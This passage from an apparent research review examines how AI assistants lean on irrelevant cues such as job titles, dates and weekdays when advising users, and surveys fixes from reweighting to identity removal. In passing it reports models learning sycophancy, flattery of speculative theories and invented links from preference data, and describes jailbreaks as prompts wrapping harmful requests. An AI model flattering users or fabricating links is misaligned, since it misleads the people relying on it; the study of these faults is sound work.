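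Guesses about a user do more damage if an assistant stores them. In a small trial with two users, Sun and colleagues had each model update its notes about a user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's notes grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, and it removed only 0.4% of them per round. Some growth was inevitable because the instructions told models to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them. But in one case, GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for the first time, which contradicted the entry or at least made it very doubtful.

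In the appointment example, an assistant might learn that a user is a nurse and store "works weekends" as a fact about her. When she asks about a Saturday appointment weeks later, the assistant retrieves the note. It then appears to rely on her actual schedule, but the note is an assumption based on her profession. The self-reflection instruction would not help, because her schedule is relevant to the question. A user who never sees the notes could easily miss the error.

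Sun and colleagues recommend that assistants record whether the user stated each fact or the model inferred it. An assistant could then treat "works weekends" as a guess and check it against the roster. This would work only if the model correctly identified its own guesses, and some models are bad at this. Qwen3-8B labeled 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, while a separate judge labeled 48.7% that way. Kimi-K2.5 erred in the opposite direction, labeling 58.2% of its claims as unsupported, compared with the judge's 43.1%.

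### Forming an impression without acting on it

A model can form an impression of a user, accurate or not, without changing its advice. An informal experiment from 2026 tested this with GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, which are newer than most of the models in the other studies. Over several messages, one invented user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same salary question.

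When asked afterwards, Gemini estimated the first user's income at roughly $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000. But it had recommended nearly identical salaries to them, about $147,500 and $145,000. Claude showed the same general pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income but named the clues it had noticed. The models had evidently formed different impressions of the two users, but this had little effect on the salaries they recommended.

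The same experiment found more influence on matters of taste. A cheerful book request with an emoji led to more romance recommendations, while a plain request led to more science fiction and thrillers. This may be because post-training discourages models from using a person's background where this would look like discrimination, but allows it where it looks like ordinary personalisation. The experiment was too small to establish this, and emojis may reveal something about a reader's taste as well as suggest a gender.

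If the explanation is right, developers may have done less to stop models from relying on occupation than on gender, because salary advice that depends on a user's gender looks unfair, while advice that mentions her nursing job looks attentive. Good results for gender or race would therefore not be enough to conclude that a model handles job titles well.

The PRISK results suggest that some models are quite likely to add a needless remark about hospital shifts when the nurse asks about an appointment. They also make it plausible that an assistant would suggest fewer alternatives, although her job might not be the reason. The claim that an assistant would tell her not to book because she is a nurse, even though the roster shows she is free, is still a hypothesis. Wang and colleagues never varied profession alone, Weeber and colleagues varied other attributes, and Fang and colleagues had no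 correct answers to compare against. Testing the claim would require minimal pairs that change only the profession and keep the roster and the other nine attributes fixed.

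## Does the calendar date change answers that do not depend on it?

Changing today's date in a model's input changes some of its answers to questions unrelated to dates. But in the most thorough experiment, the changes largely cancelled out, which suggests that the model's answers are unstable rather than that it uses the date as a shortcut. There is much less evidence about weekdays, the cue in the appointment example.

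### How the date gets in

Zahran and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. The chat templates of five models insert the date from the computer's clock. The sixth, Llama 3.1's, inserts 26 July 2024 unless the developer supplies another date. Granite and Mistral include the date in their default hidden instructions, so it disappears if developers replace those with their own.

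None of the six templates states the day of the week. They use formats such as "14 Jul 2026" and "2026-06-17", so a model can follow a weekday rule only if it works out the weekday (Tuesday for the first date) or finds it elsewhere, for instance in the user's question. A model that miscalculates the weekday may read the wrong line of a roster and give bad advice without using any shortcut. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests this kind of skill, for example by asking models to find the date of "the Monday after next" from a given starting date.

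### The same test on different days

The four benchmarks covered school maths, programming, following precise instructions, and multiple-choice questions in algebra, anatomy, astronomy and business ethics. Each model answered 96 questions per benchmark under nine dates, which were a fixed baseline date and eight random dates from 2024 to 2026. The models always chose the most likely next token, so repeating a test with the same date produced exactly the same text. Any difference between two dates therefore came from the date. The main measure was churn:

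churn = questions that switch between right and wrong / all questions

Averaged over all 36 pairs of dates, churn across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark had a median of 6.6% and a maximum of 23.7%. When the date moved by one day, the median was 4.3%. For comparison, Zahran and colleagues kept the date fixed and reduced the batch size, the number of questions the computer processes together, from 32 to 8. Batch size is unrelated to a question's content, but it can slightly change the rounding in the model's calculations. Reducing it switched 4.2% of the answers.

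| Model | Two dates from 2024–2026 | Consecutive days | Different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% |

One algebra problem was to solve x² + 1 = 0 in a number system where 2 counts as 0. With the date 10 February 2025, Llama 3.2 calculated 1² + 1 = 2, did not reduce this to 0, and answered that there was no solution. With 12 February, it correctly answered x = 1. Neither date is relevant to the problem. The model was probably close to giving either answer, so a small change in its input was enough to change the result.

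Some pairs of dates made a larger difference. GPT-OSS followed the instructions correctly in 72.9% of cases on its best date and 49.0% on its worst. This is the most extreme gap among about 15 dates per benchmark, so it overstates what a developer would usually see. On the worst date, the model failed to reach a final answer in 42 of 96 cases, compared with 28 on the baseline date. The researchers also searched outside 2024–2026 for dates that would disrupt the models. These dates did far more damage to the two Llama models, lowering their accuracy by up to 36.5 percentage points.

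### Why this looks like unsteadiness

Between two ordinary dates, average accuracy typically changed by only 2.3 points. About 20 of SmolLM3's 96 programming answers switched between right and wrong, but its score changed by only 3.5 points because the switches mostly cancelled out, with roughly 12 in one direction and 8 in the other. In a sign test, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about half the time. Across all models and benchmarks, only 2 of 192 comparisons between a random date and the baseline were significant at the usual 5% level, while chance alone could produce nine or ten. One of the two was an improvement.

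A model's answers can depend on the date even when its accuracy hardly changes. Suppose "yes" is the right answer to half the questions in a test, and a model says "yes" more often on Saturdays. It would correctly answer some questions that it gets wrong on other days, but it would get about as many others wrong, so its accuracy would hardly change. To detect this, researchers have to record which answer the model gives as well as whether it is right.

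Another of Zahran and colleagues' tests comes close to doing this. They gave the models 100 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones and counted refusals. If a date made a model more inclined to refuse, the extra refusals would raise the rate instead of cancelling out. None of the ordinary dates changed any model's rate significantly, although 100 requests may be too few to detect a small effect.

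For the two Llama models, the month accounted for 41–63% of the variation in how strongly a date shifted the output, and January dates shifted Llama 3.2's output five times as much as the median date did. For Mistral, the year mattered most. These figures measure how far the output moved, not which answers it moved towards. January is also the month furthest from the July baseline, so that distance, rather than January itself, may explain the Llama result.

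The researchers measured this shift for all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 but did not compare days of the week. Their consecutive-day test also provides little evidence about weekends, because all of its pairs fell within Monday to Friday except one for SmolLM3, which went from Sunday 14 June to Monday 15 June 2026.

To show a weekday shortcut, a tester would need to find that the same kind of answer recurs on the same kind of day. They could check this with the appointment pairs by putting the dates of a dozen Mondays and a dozen Fridays from different months into the hidden instructions, so that tomorrow is a Tuesday or a Saturday. One Monday and one Friday would not be enough, because their dates also have different digits, which might affect the answer.

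### The winter-break claim of 2023

An earlier claim was that answers get shorter when the model is told it is December. In December 2023, when users were complaining that ChatGPT had become lazy, the data scientist Rob Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with hidden instructions stating that it was either May or December. He collected 477 answers for each month. Their average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5% that would very rarely occur by chance.

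TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* credits Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School with the explanation that the model had learned from people to slow down for the holidays. That would be a shortcut, because people may well write less in December, but the amount of code a task needs does not depend on the month. However, SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reported that another researcher disputed the idea and called it impossible to prove.

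Lynch's figures are good evidence that his two sets of instructions led to different average lengths on that task, but weak evidence of a winter effect, because he compared only two months and one task. Collecting 477 answers per month reduces the role of chance, but doesn't show whether April and October would have differed just as much. Zahran and colleagues found that the length of individual answers differed between two ordinary dates by an average of 5% to 27%, depending on the model. Convincing evidence of a winter effect would need to cover many tasks and all twelve months, and show shorter answers clustering around the holidays. Even that would not show that the answers were worse, since a shorter program can be just as good.

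### How models represent weekdays

A weekday shortcut is possible only if the model can easily tell the days apart. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined this in three open models that had not been post-trained. They recorded the models' activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) at the day's name in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". Earlier researchers had found that the average activations for the seven days lie in calendar order around a ring.

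Gupta and colleagues tested whether positions between two days on the ring have any meaning in the model. They moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at an early layer and measured the effect on later layers. The steps had little effect near each weekday but a large effect between weekdays, as if the model were switching from one day to the next. Sentences expressing doubt, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", mostly weakened the signal for one of the days without producing a position halfway between them.

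The days also remained distinct in ordinary web text. The preceding words shifted the activations considerably, but in much the same way for all seven days. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

The weekday is therefore a highly available feature, in the terms Hermann and colleagues used for classifiers, at least when the text names it. But a model can represent a feature clearly without basing its advice on it. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues showing that a model may arrange such concepts in a circle without using the circle in its calculations. The experiments by Gupta and colleagues involved no advice and did not test whether Saturday and Sunday share a feature meaning "free time".

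### Assumptions about the working week

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether assistants wrongly assume Monday-to-Friday work, a Saturday–Sunday weekend or particular holidays when they plan for someone. None of the experiments described here gave an assistant a shift worker's roster and changed only the weekday. Calendar benchmarks do not provide this evidence if they state which convention to use. For example, *When 1+1 ≠ 2* asks for the first date of a week after specifying that weeks start on Sunday, so a correct answer does not show what the model would otherwise have assumed.

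The link between Saturday and free time, like the link between the timing of a blood test and survival, depends on people's habits, which vary between countries. *Circadian patterns of Wikipedia editorial activity* (2011) found that people edited the Arabic and Persian Wikipedias more on Fridays and weekends, and noted that Friday was then a public holiday in the countries concerned.

The closest evidence on what models assume comes from a study by Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026). *Location Not Found* tested 32 models on questions whose answers depend on the country, such as when the tax year ends, which days make up the weekend and which day starts the working week, without naming a country. In languages other than English, the models gave the US answer 50% of the time on average, though it would have been right only 26% of the time for the countries where those languages are spoken.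 The bias was stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in the same models before that training.

In 17.5% of responses, the models gave the correct local answer and needlessly added the American one. In 6.5%, they gave the American answer instead of the local one, which is much more likely to mislead someone.

These percentages combine all the questions, so they do not measure how often a model assumed the wrong weekend. That would also be hard to measure with these 12 languages, because most of the countries they cover have a Saturday and Sunday weekend, as the US does. Hebrew is the clearest exception, since the working week in Israel usually starts on Sunday. Arabic and Persian were not included.

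A wrong default is also not necessarily a shortcut, since the assistant may not know the user's country. It would be a shortcut if the user had said she works on Sundays and the assistant still planned her Sunday as a day off.

### Remembering that the calendar is a poor guide

A user who corrects such an assumption in one conversation may have to rely on the assistant to remember the correction in the next. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of memory with 61,210 questions about long series of invented conversations. In one series, the assistant told the user that ordinary planning advice did not suit her job and that the calendar alone was not a reliable guide to her workload. The assistant blamed "human spillover", apparently meaning that other people kept disrupting her plans.

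A later question asked which planning assumptions the assistant had rejected. The automatic judge accepted the answers of 10 of the 20 models, but three of those answers did not mention the calendar. Most of the ten models that failed recalled the phrase "human spillover" but also left out the calendar.

This question tests recall, so it does not show that any model would have planned the user's week badly. The overall results suggest that a user's correction could get lost because the assistant fails to save or retrieve it. When Tao and colleagues supplied the relevant memories, the models answered 78.7% to 96.3% of the questions correctly. When the models had to build and search their own memory, open-weight models averaged 47.7% and commercial ones 57.4%. A nurse who has already explained that she works most weekends might therefore get advice based on office hours the next time she asks.

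## What reduces reliance on cues, and at what cost?

Developers can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut during training, or later by controlling what reaches the model along with each question. Training remedies have greatly improved accuracy on counterexamples, but most of them require someone to identify the misleading cue in advance. Controlling the input means deciding which of a user's details matter, and a wrong decision can remove a fact that the answer depends on.

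### Rebalancing the training data

A cue becomes less useful to a model when the training data contain more counterexamples. Developers can write new ones, give more weight to those they have, or discard conforming cases. In the logistic regression example, where 10% of cases were counterexamples, the first pull on the cue's weight was 1.2. If each counterexample counts nine times, this becomes:

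pull on w₂ = 0.5 × (0.9 × 3 − 9 × 0.1 × 3) = 0

The pull on the decisive weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the model starts by learning the right feature.

However, reweighting adds no new information, and a large network can still memorise a few counterexamples even if each counts nine times. The survey by Jiang and colleagues cites evidence that worst-group accuracy can fall late in training when developers sample small groups more often or give errors on those groups more weight. It also cites a finding that very large models did better on the worst group when researchers instead discarded some of the majority group's data. But if 100 of 1,000 appointment questions are counterexamples, balancing the set this way leaves only 200 questions.

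New counterexamples avoid both problems, and adding true inventions to Tülu 3's training data reduced its false denials. For the appointment question, a program could easily write counterexamples by reversing the user's duty in the roster and changing the right answer to match. Writing them is harder for questions where reasonable people disagree about the right answer.

### Training on the worst group

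*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or Group DRO, changes what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average loss (the model's error) over all examples. Group DRO instead looks for the model with the smallest value of:

worst-group loss = largest of the average losses of the groups

Suppose the weekday rule has an average loss of 0.1 on 900 conforming cases and 2.0 on 100 counterexamples, for an overall average of 0.29. A model that uses the roster imperfectly has a loss of 0.35 on both groups. Ordinary training minimizes the overall average, so it selects the weekday rule (0.29 against 0.35), while group DRO minimizes the highest group loss and selects the roster model (0.35 against 2.0). In practice, group DRO gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses during training.

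Sagawa and colleagues tested this in 2019 on Waterbirds, their set of pasted bird pictures. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% with the usual settings, and to 84.6% with a much stronger penalty on large weights. The penalty mattered because a network that fits every training picture almost perfectly has near-zero loss in every group, so no group stands out as the worst. The penalty was not enough by itself, since ordinary training with the same penalty scored only 21.3% in the worst group.

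Average accuracy was slightly lower, at 96.6% compared with 97.3%. The larger drawback is that Group DRO requires a group label for every training example.

### Retraining only the last layer

In 2023, Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a correction needing much less computation could work as well. The last layer of an image classifier assigns weights to the features that earlier layers have extracted. The researchers found that networks with ordinary training had often learned good features of the birds but gave the backgrounds too much weight. Their method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the earlier layers fixed and retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. On Waterbirds, its accuracy was about 93% in the worst group and 94% on average.

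Only the small balanced set needs group labels. But the method depends on the earlier layers having learned the decisive feature, because the last layer can't use information they have discarded.

These results came from data with enough counterexamples to guide the choice of training settings. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five remedies for image classifiers under harsher conditions, with little data and a very strong link between cue and answer. Counterexamples were also scarce in the validation data, which developers use to choose settings, so the choice was unreliable. If only five validation pictures are counterexamples, one picture changes the measured accuracy on them by 20 percentage points.

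Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistently effective of the five methods. It alters training pictures just enough to change the classifier's decision, then adds them to the training data. It was also the only method that did not need group labels, although the altered pictures still need correct answers. Bender also led the work that introduced this method, so the result would be more convincing if it came from an independent team.

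### Training a model to give the same answer

Developers can train language models directly on minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ only in an irrelevant cue. *Consistency training* teaches the model to respond to both prompts in the same way. In one version, bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers a prompt without the cue. The developer then adds the cue and trains the model to give its original answer, so no one has to write answers for it to learn from.

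Chua and colleagues introduced this version in 2024 and tested it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training against one kind of misleading cue reduced biased reasoning from that cue by 86% on new tasks. It also reduced biased reasoning from kinds of cue that were not in the training by 37% on average. This suggests that developers don't need to list every cue, although most of the effect of the unlisted cues remained.

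Irpan, Turner and colleagues applied the idea to a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They tried training on answers and also training the model's internal activations to match those for the prompt without the cue. Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but training on answers worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's safeguards. Because the current model generates the answers, training on them also avoids teaching it outdated habits from an older data set.

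Consistency is not the same as accuracy. If the model's original answer is wrong, this training spreads the mistake to the other prompt.

The developer also has to choose pairs of prompts in which the cue is irrelevant. If neither prompt mentions the user's schedule, training the assistant to answer both identically would teach it not to ask a nurse about her shifts.

### Cues that nobody has listed

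Rebalancing, Group DRO and last-layer retraining all depend on someone naming the cue or sorting examples into groups. One yes-or-no cue and a yes-or-no answer make four groups. Ten such cues and the answer make 2¹¹ = 2,048 groups, many of which would contain no examples. An assistant encounters far more than ten cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* identified 124 distinct types of spurious correlation in GPT-4o's errors on questions about images alone.

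Methods for reducing reliance on one shortcut can also increase reliance on others, as Li (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. An assistant that stops using the weekday might rely more on the job title, so developers should test both cues after correcting either.

Newer methods try to find the groups automatically. Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) trains a model briefly, then trains a second model with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. If the first model learned the cue, its errors will mostly be counterexamples to it. The method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and Group DRO, averaged over four tasks, but it still needed group labels for a small validation set.

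In their survey, Jiang and colleagues describe many later variations. Some infer groups from clusters in a model's internal features, some use a language model to suggest relevant concepts, and others look for features that a model learns suspiciously early. They report that several improve worst-group performance. But Delzer and Bender point out that published gains often depend on the data and settings, and that ordinary training has sometimes done just as well in independent comparisons.

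Their own experiments give another reason for caution. They reran the methods that need group labels using labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups pictures by the regions that influenced a model's decision. The analysis worked poorly when the features were complex or the smallest groups were tiny, which is when a developer most needs help. Errors can also have causes other than the cue. If the appointment assistant fails on long rosters, many of the examples it gets wrong will have nothing to do with the weekday.

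### Inspecting preference data before training

Another approach is to look for unwanted patterns in the data before a model learns them. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) does this for Dolci, a public preference dataset with a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt. *Predictive data debugging*, a summary by Goodfire, the research company behind the work, describes the problem of working out which of 260,000 preference pairs caused a fault.

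They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks down a language model's activations into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The search for patterns tied to certain prompts has four steps:

1. The autoencoder records which features are active in each prompt, and how their activity differs between the preferred and rejected answers.
2. Software groups features that tend to occur together, such as those for religious subjects.
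3. For each kind of prompt, it calculates how much more the preferred answers express a concept than the rejected ones, and subtracts the same difference for all other prompts.
4. It ranks the results for a person to inspect.

Suppose that 30% of the preferred answers to nurses mention weekend shifts, compared with 10% of the rejected ones, a difference of 20 percentage points. If the difference for everyone else is 2 points, the score is 20 − 2 = 18 points. The actual method uses the strength of features instead of counting mentions. From a high score, the developer would learn that preference training may teach the assistant to associate nurses with weekend work, even if nobody had thought to check for that association.

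To test the predictions, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and measured how its answers changed. Predictions about the data as a whole explained 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9), while predictions about patterns tied to particular prompts explained 58%. Such patterns often involve only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. A link between nurses and weekends would probably be one of these rarer patterns. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the figures may be lower for new prompts.

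The search found problems that were not on any list. Some of the data rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model was easier to misuse. Other data rewarded flattering answers to people with speculative physics theories, or answers with links to sensitive resources. Those links were almost always made up.

Finding these patterns was easier than removing them. Bhalla and colleagues tried filtering the data, steering the model's activations, adding a prompt that accounts for the unwanted behaviour during training, and changing the reward:

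new reward = original reward − λ × score for the unwanted concept

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. The best of these remedies lowered the average for each of four behaviours tied to particular prompts, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the made-up links. The researchers suggest that narrow behaviours are mixed up with broader ones. Flattery about physics, for instance, may be hard to separate from the model's general sycophancy, which was already high before preference training.

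Corrections also had side effects. Targeting one kind of formatting, such as bold text, often reduced the model's use of tables and emojis as well. That may be welcome for formatting, but a correction against the assumption that nurses work weekends could also make an assistant less likely to mention night shifts to a nurse who asks about sleep.

The method compares preferred answers with rejected ones, so it would miss an assumption that appears equally often in both. It also cannot find everything a model learned in earlier training. Filtering examples of questionable fan fiction from the preference data did not stop the model from writing more of it, and the researchers found a much larger group of such examples in the previous training stage's data.

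Developers can also trace a fault back to the training data, as Murray and colleagues did with Tülu 3. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* describes an experiment on a harmful behaviour that arose during the preference training of OLMo 2. The researchers ranked the training examples, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and retrained the model. Retraining is expensive, but it can confirm that the top-ranked examples caused the behaviour, whereas the ranking alone is only suggestive.

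### Removing irrelevant details from the question

Remedies applied when a model is used leave the model itself unchanged, so they also work with commercial models whose weights are secret. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) remove details about the user's identity from a question when the answer does not depend on them.

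The reason for changing the input comes from an experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. The model's accuracy on factual questions varied by up to 3.8% depending on who the user claimed to be. Yet a simple classifier that read the model's activations distinguished true answers from false ones with 86–87% accuracy for every identity. The model seems to retain the relevant information, although this result does not prove that it uses that information when it answers.

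The method has three stages. First, software finds identity terms in the question, and a language model judges whether removing each one would change what information the answer needs. The model is instructed to keep a term if the answer would be entirely different without it, or when the case is unclear. Next, the model deletes the other terms and answers the rewritten question. An optional last stage adapts the style of this neutral answer to the user, checks that the meaning is unchanged, and returns the neutral answer if it isn't.

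For example, if a high school student asks which countries use the euro, the method removes "high school student" before answering. It can then simplify the wording for the student without changing the list of countries.

Zhang and colleagues tested 18 identities, covering education, religion, race, employment, age and gender. They measured bias as the average distance between the score for each identity and the mean score for all of them:

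bias = average of |score for one identity − mean score|

The table averages their results over three models, in percentage points.

| Test | Ordinary prompt | Instruction to ignore identity | Irrelevant identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 1.09 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 1.78 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
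| Refusing harmful requests (Do-Not-Answer) | 0.86 | 1.22 | 0.51 |

The reported reduction averaged 66.3%. Telling the model to ignore the user's identity was much less reliable and made refusals of harmful requests more uneven. Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested only on the factual questions, showed a reduction of 80.6%.

The original differences were small, however. A bias of 1.09 means accuracy for a typical identity differed from the mean by about one percentage point. The high figure for academic questions came mostly from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, whose bias fell from 4.48 to 0.25. The measure also ignores the direction of errors, and the results come from a single run, so some of the bias may reflect random variation rather than a shortcut.

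If the rewriting works, reliance on cues is almost certain to fall, because questions from 18 different users become nearly the same question. Accuracy is therefore a more useful check. Llama's answers to the rewritten questions were about as accurate as its answers to questions that had never mentioned an identity. The largest loss was one percentage point, on academic questions.

The researchers also checked 500 rewritten questions by hand and approved 98.8% of them. One mistake was deleting "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. Another was keeping "full-time worker" in a question about whether Americans work longer hours, probably because the topics were similar. The approval rate may be lower in everyday use, because the researchers had added the identities to general factual questions, where they were nearly always irrelevant. Deleting every identity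 would probably also have scored well on this test.

Zhang and colleagues left out requests for advice, which are a harder test, because a user's identity may affect the best answer. They also tested only details that users state in the question, but assistants often get such details from profiles and memories. Only two of the identities they tested concerned work, "full-time worker" and "unemployed", and neither is a job title.

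### Why not delete every personal detail?

Deleting all personal details would be simpler than judging which ones are relevant, and it would prevent any stated job title from affecting the advice. But it would also remove details that the right answer depends on. A nurse could not learn about a tax deduction for nurses, and a teenager recovering from anorexia might get ordinary advice about losing weight. In Litvak and Leqi's tests, models gave harmful advice less often when they had a short stored memory about the user.

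A detail can be worth keeping even when it does not decide the answer. In the appointment example without a roster, the assistant used the job title to decide whom to ask about shifts, which worked far better than asking everyone or no one. Zhang and colleagues' test might delete "nurse" because the booking question makes sense without it. The assistant would then lose its best reason to ask about shifts.

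Deleting a cue may not remove the information it conveys. A roster with night shifts on a ward reveals the user's profession almost as clearly as the word "nurse" does. Similarly, the X-rays revealed the hospital even without the metal token.

### Choosing memories and asking the user

When details come from memory, a developer can control which ones reach the model. Systems that select memories by topic will often choose the wrong ones. For example, a question about a Saturday appointment matches both the user's roster and a stored guess that she works weekends. A better procedure would first have a model list the facts that could answer the question, then search for them, and supply a stored guess only if the search found nothing more reliable.

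Selecting which profile details to give the model should work better than supplying all of them and telling it to be careful, because a model cannot narrow its suggestions based on details it has not received. The self-reflection prompt in PRISK did little to restore the useful options that models had left out. But strict selection may omit something important that looks unrelated, such as a note about chest tightness when the user asks how to relieve stress.

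If the deciding fact is not in memory, the assistant can ask for it when the answer is worth the user's time. But an assistant with a strong shortcut may not notice that anything is missing unless something prompts it to look, such as a list of missing facts. If it treats "nurse" as proof that the user works on Saturday, it has no reason to ask about the user's shifts, and the developer would have to correct that assumption through training.
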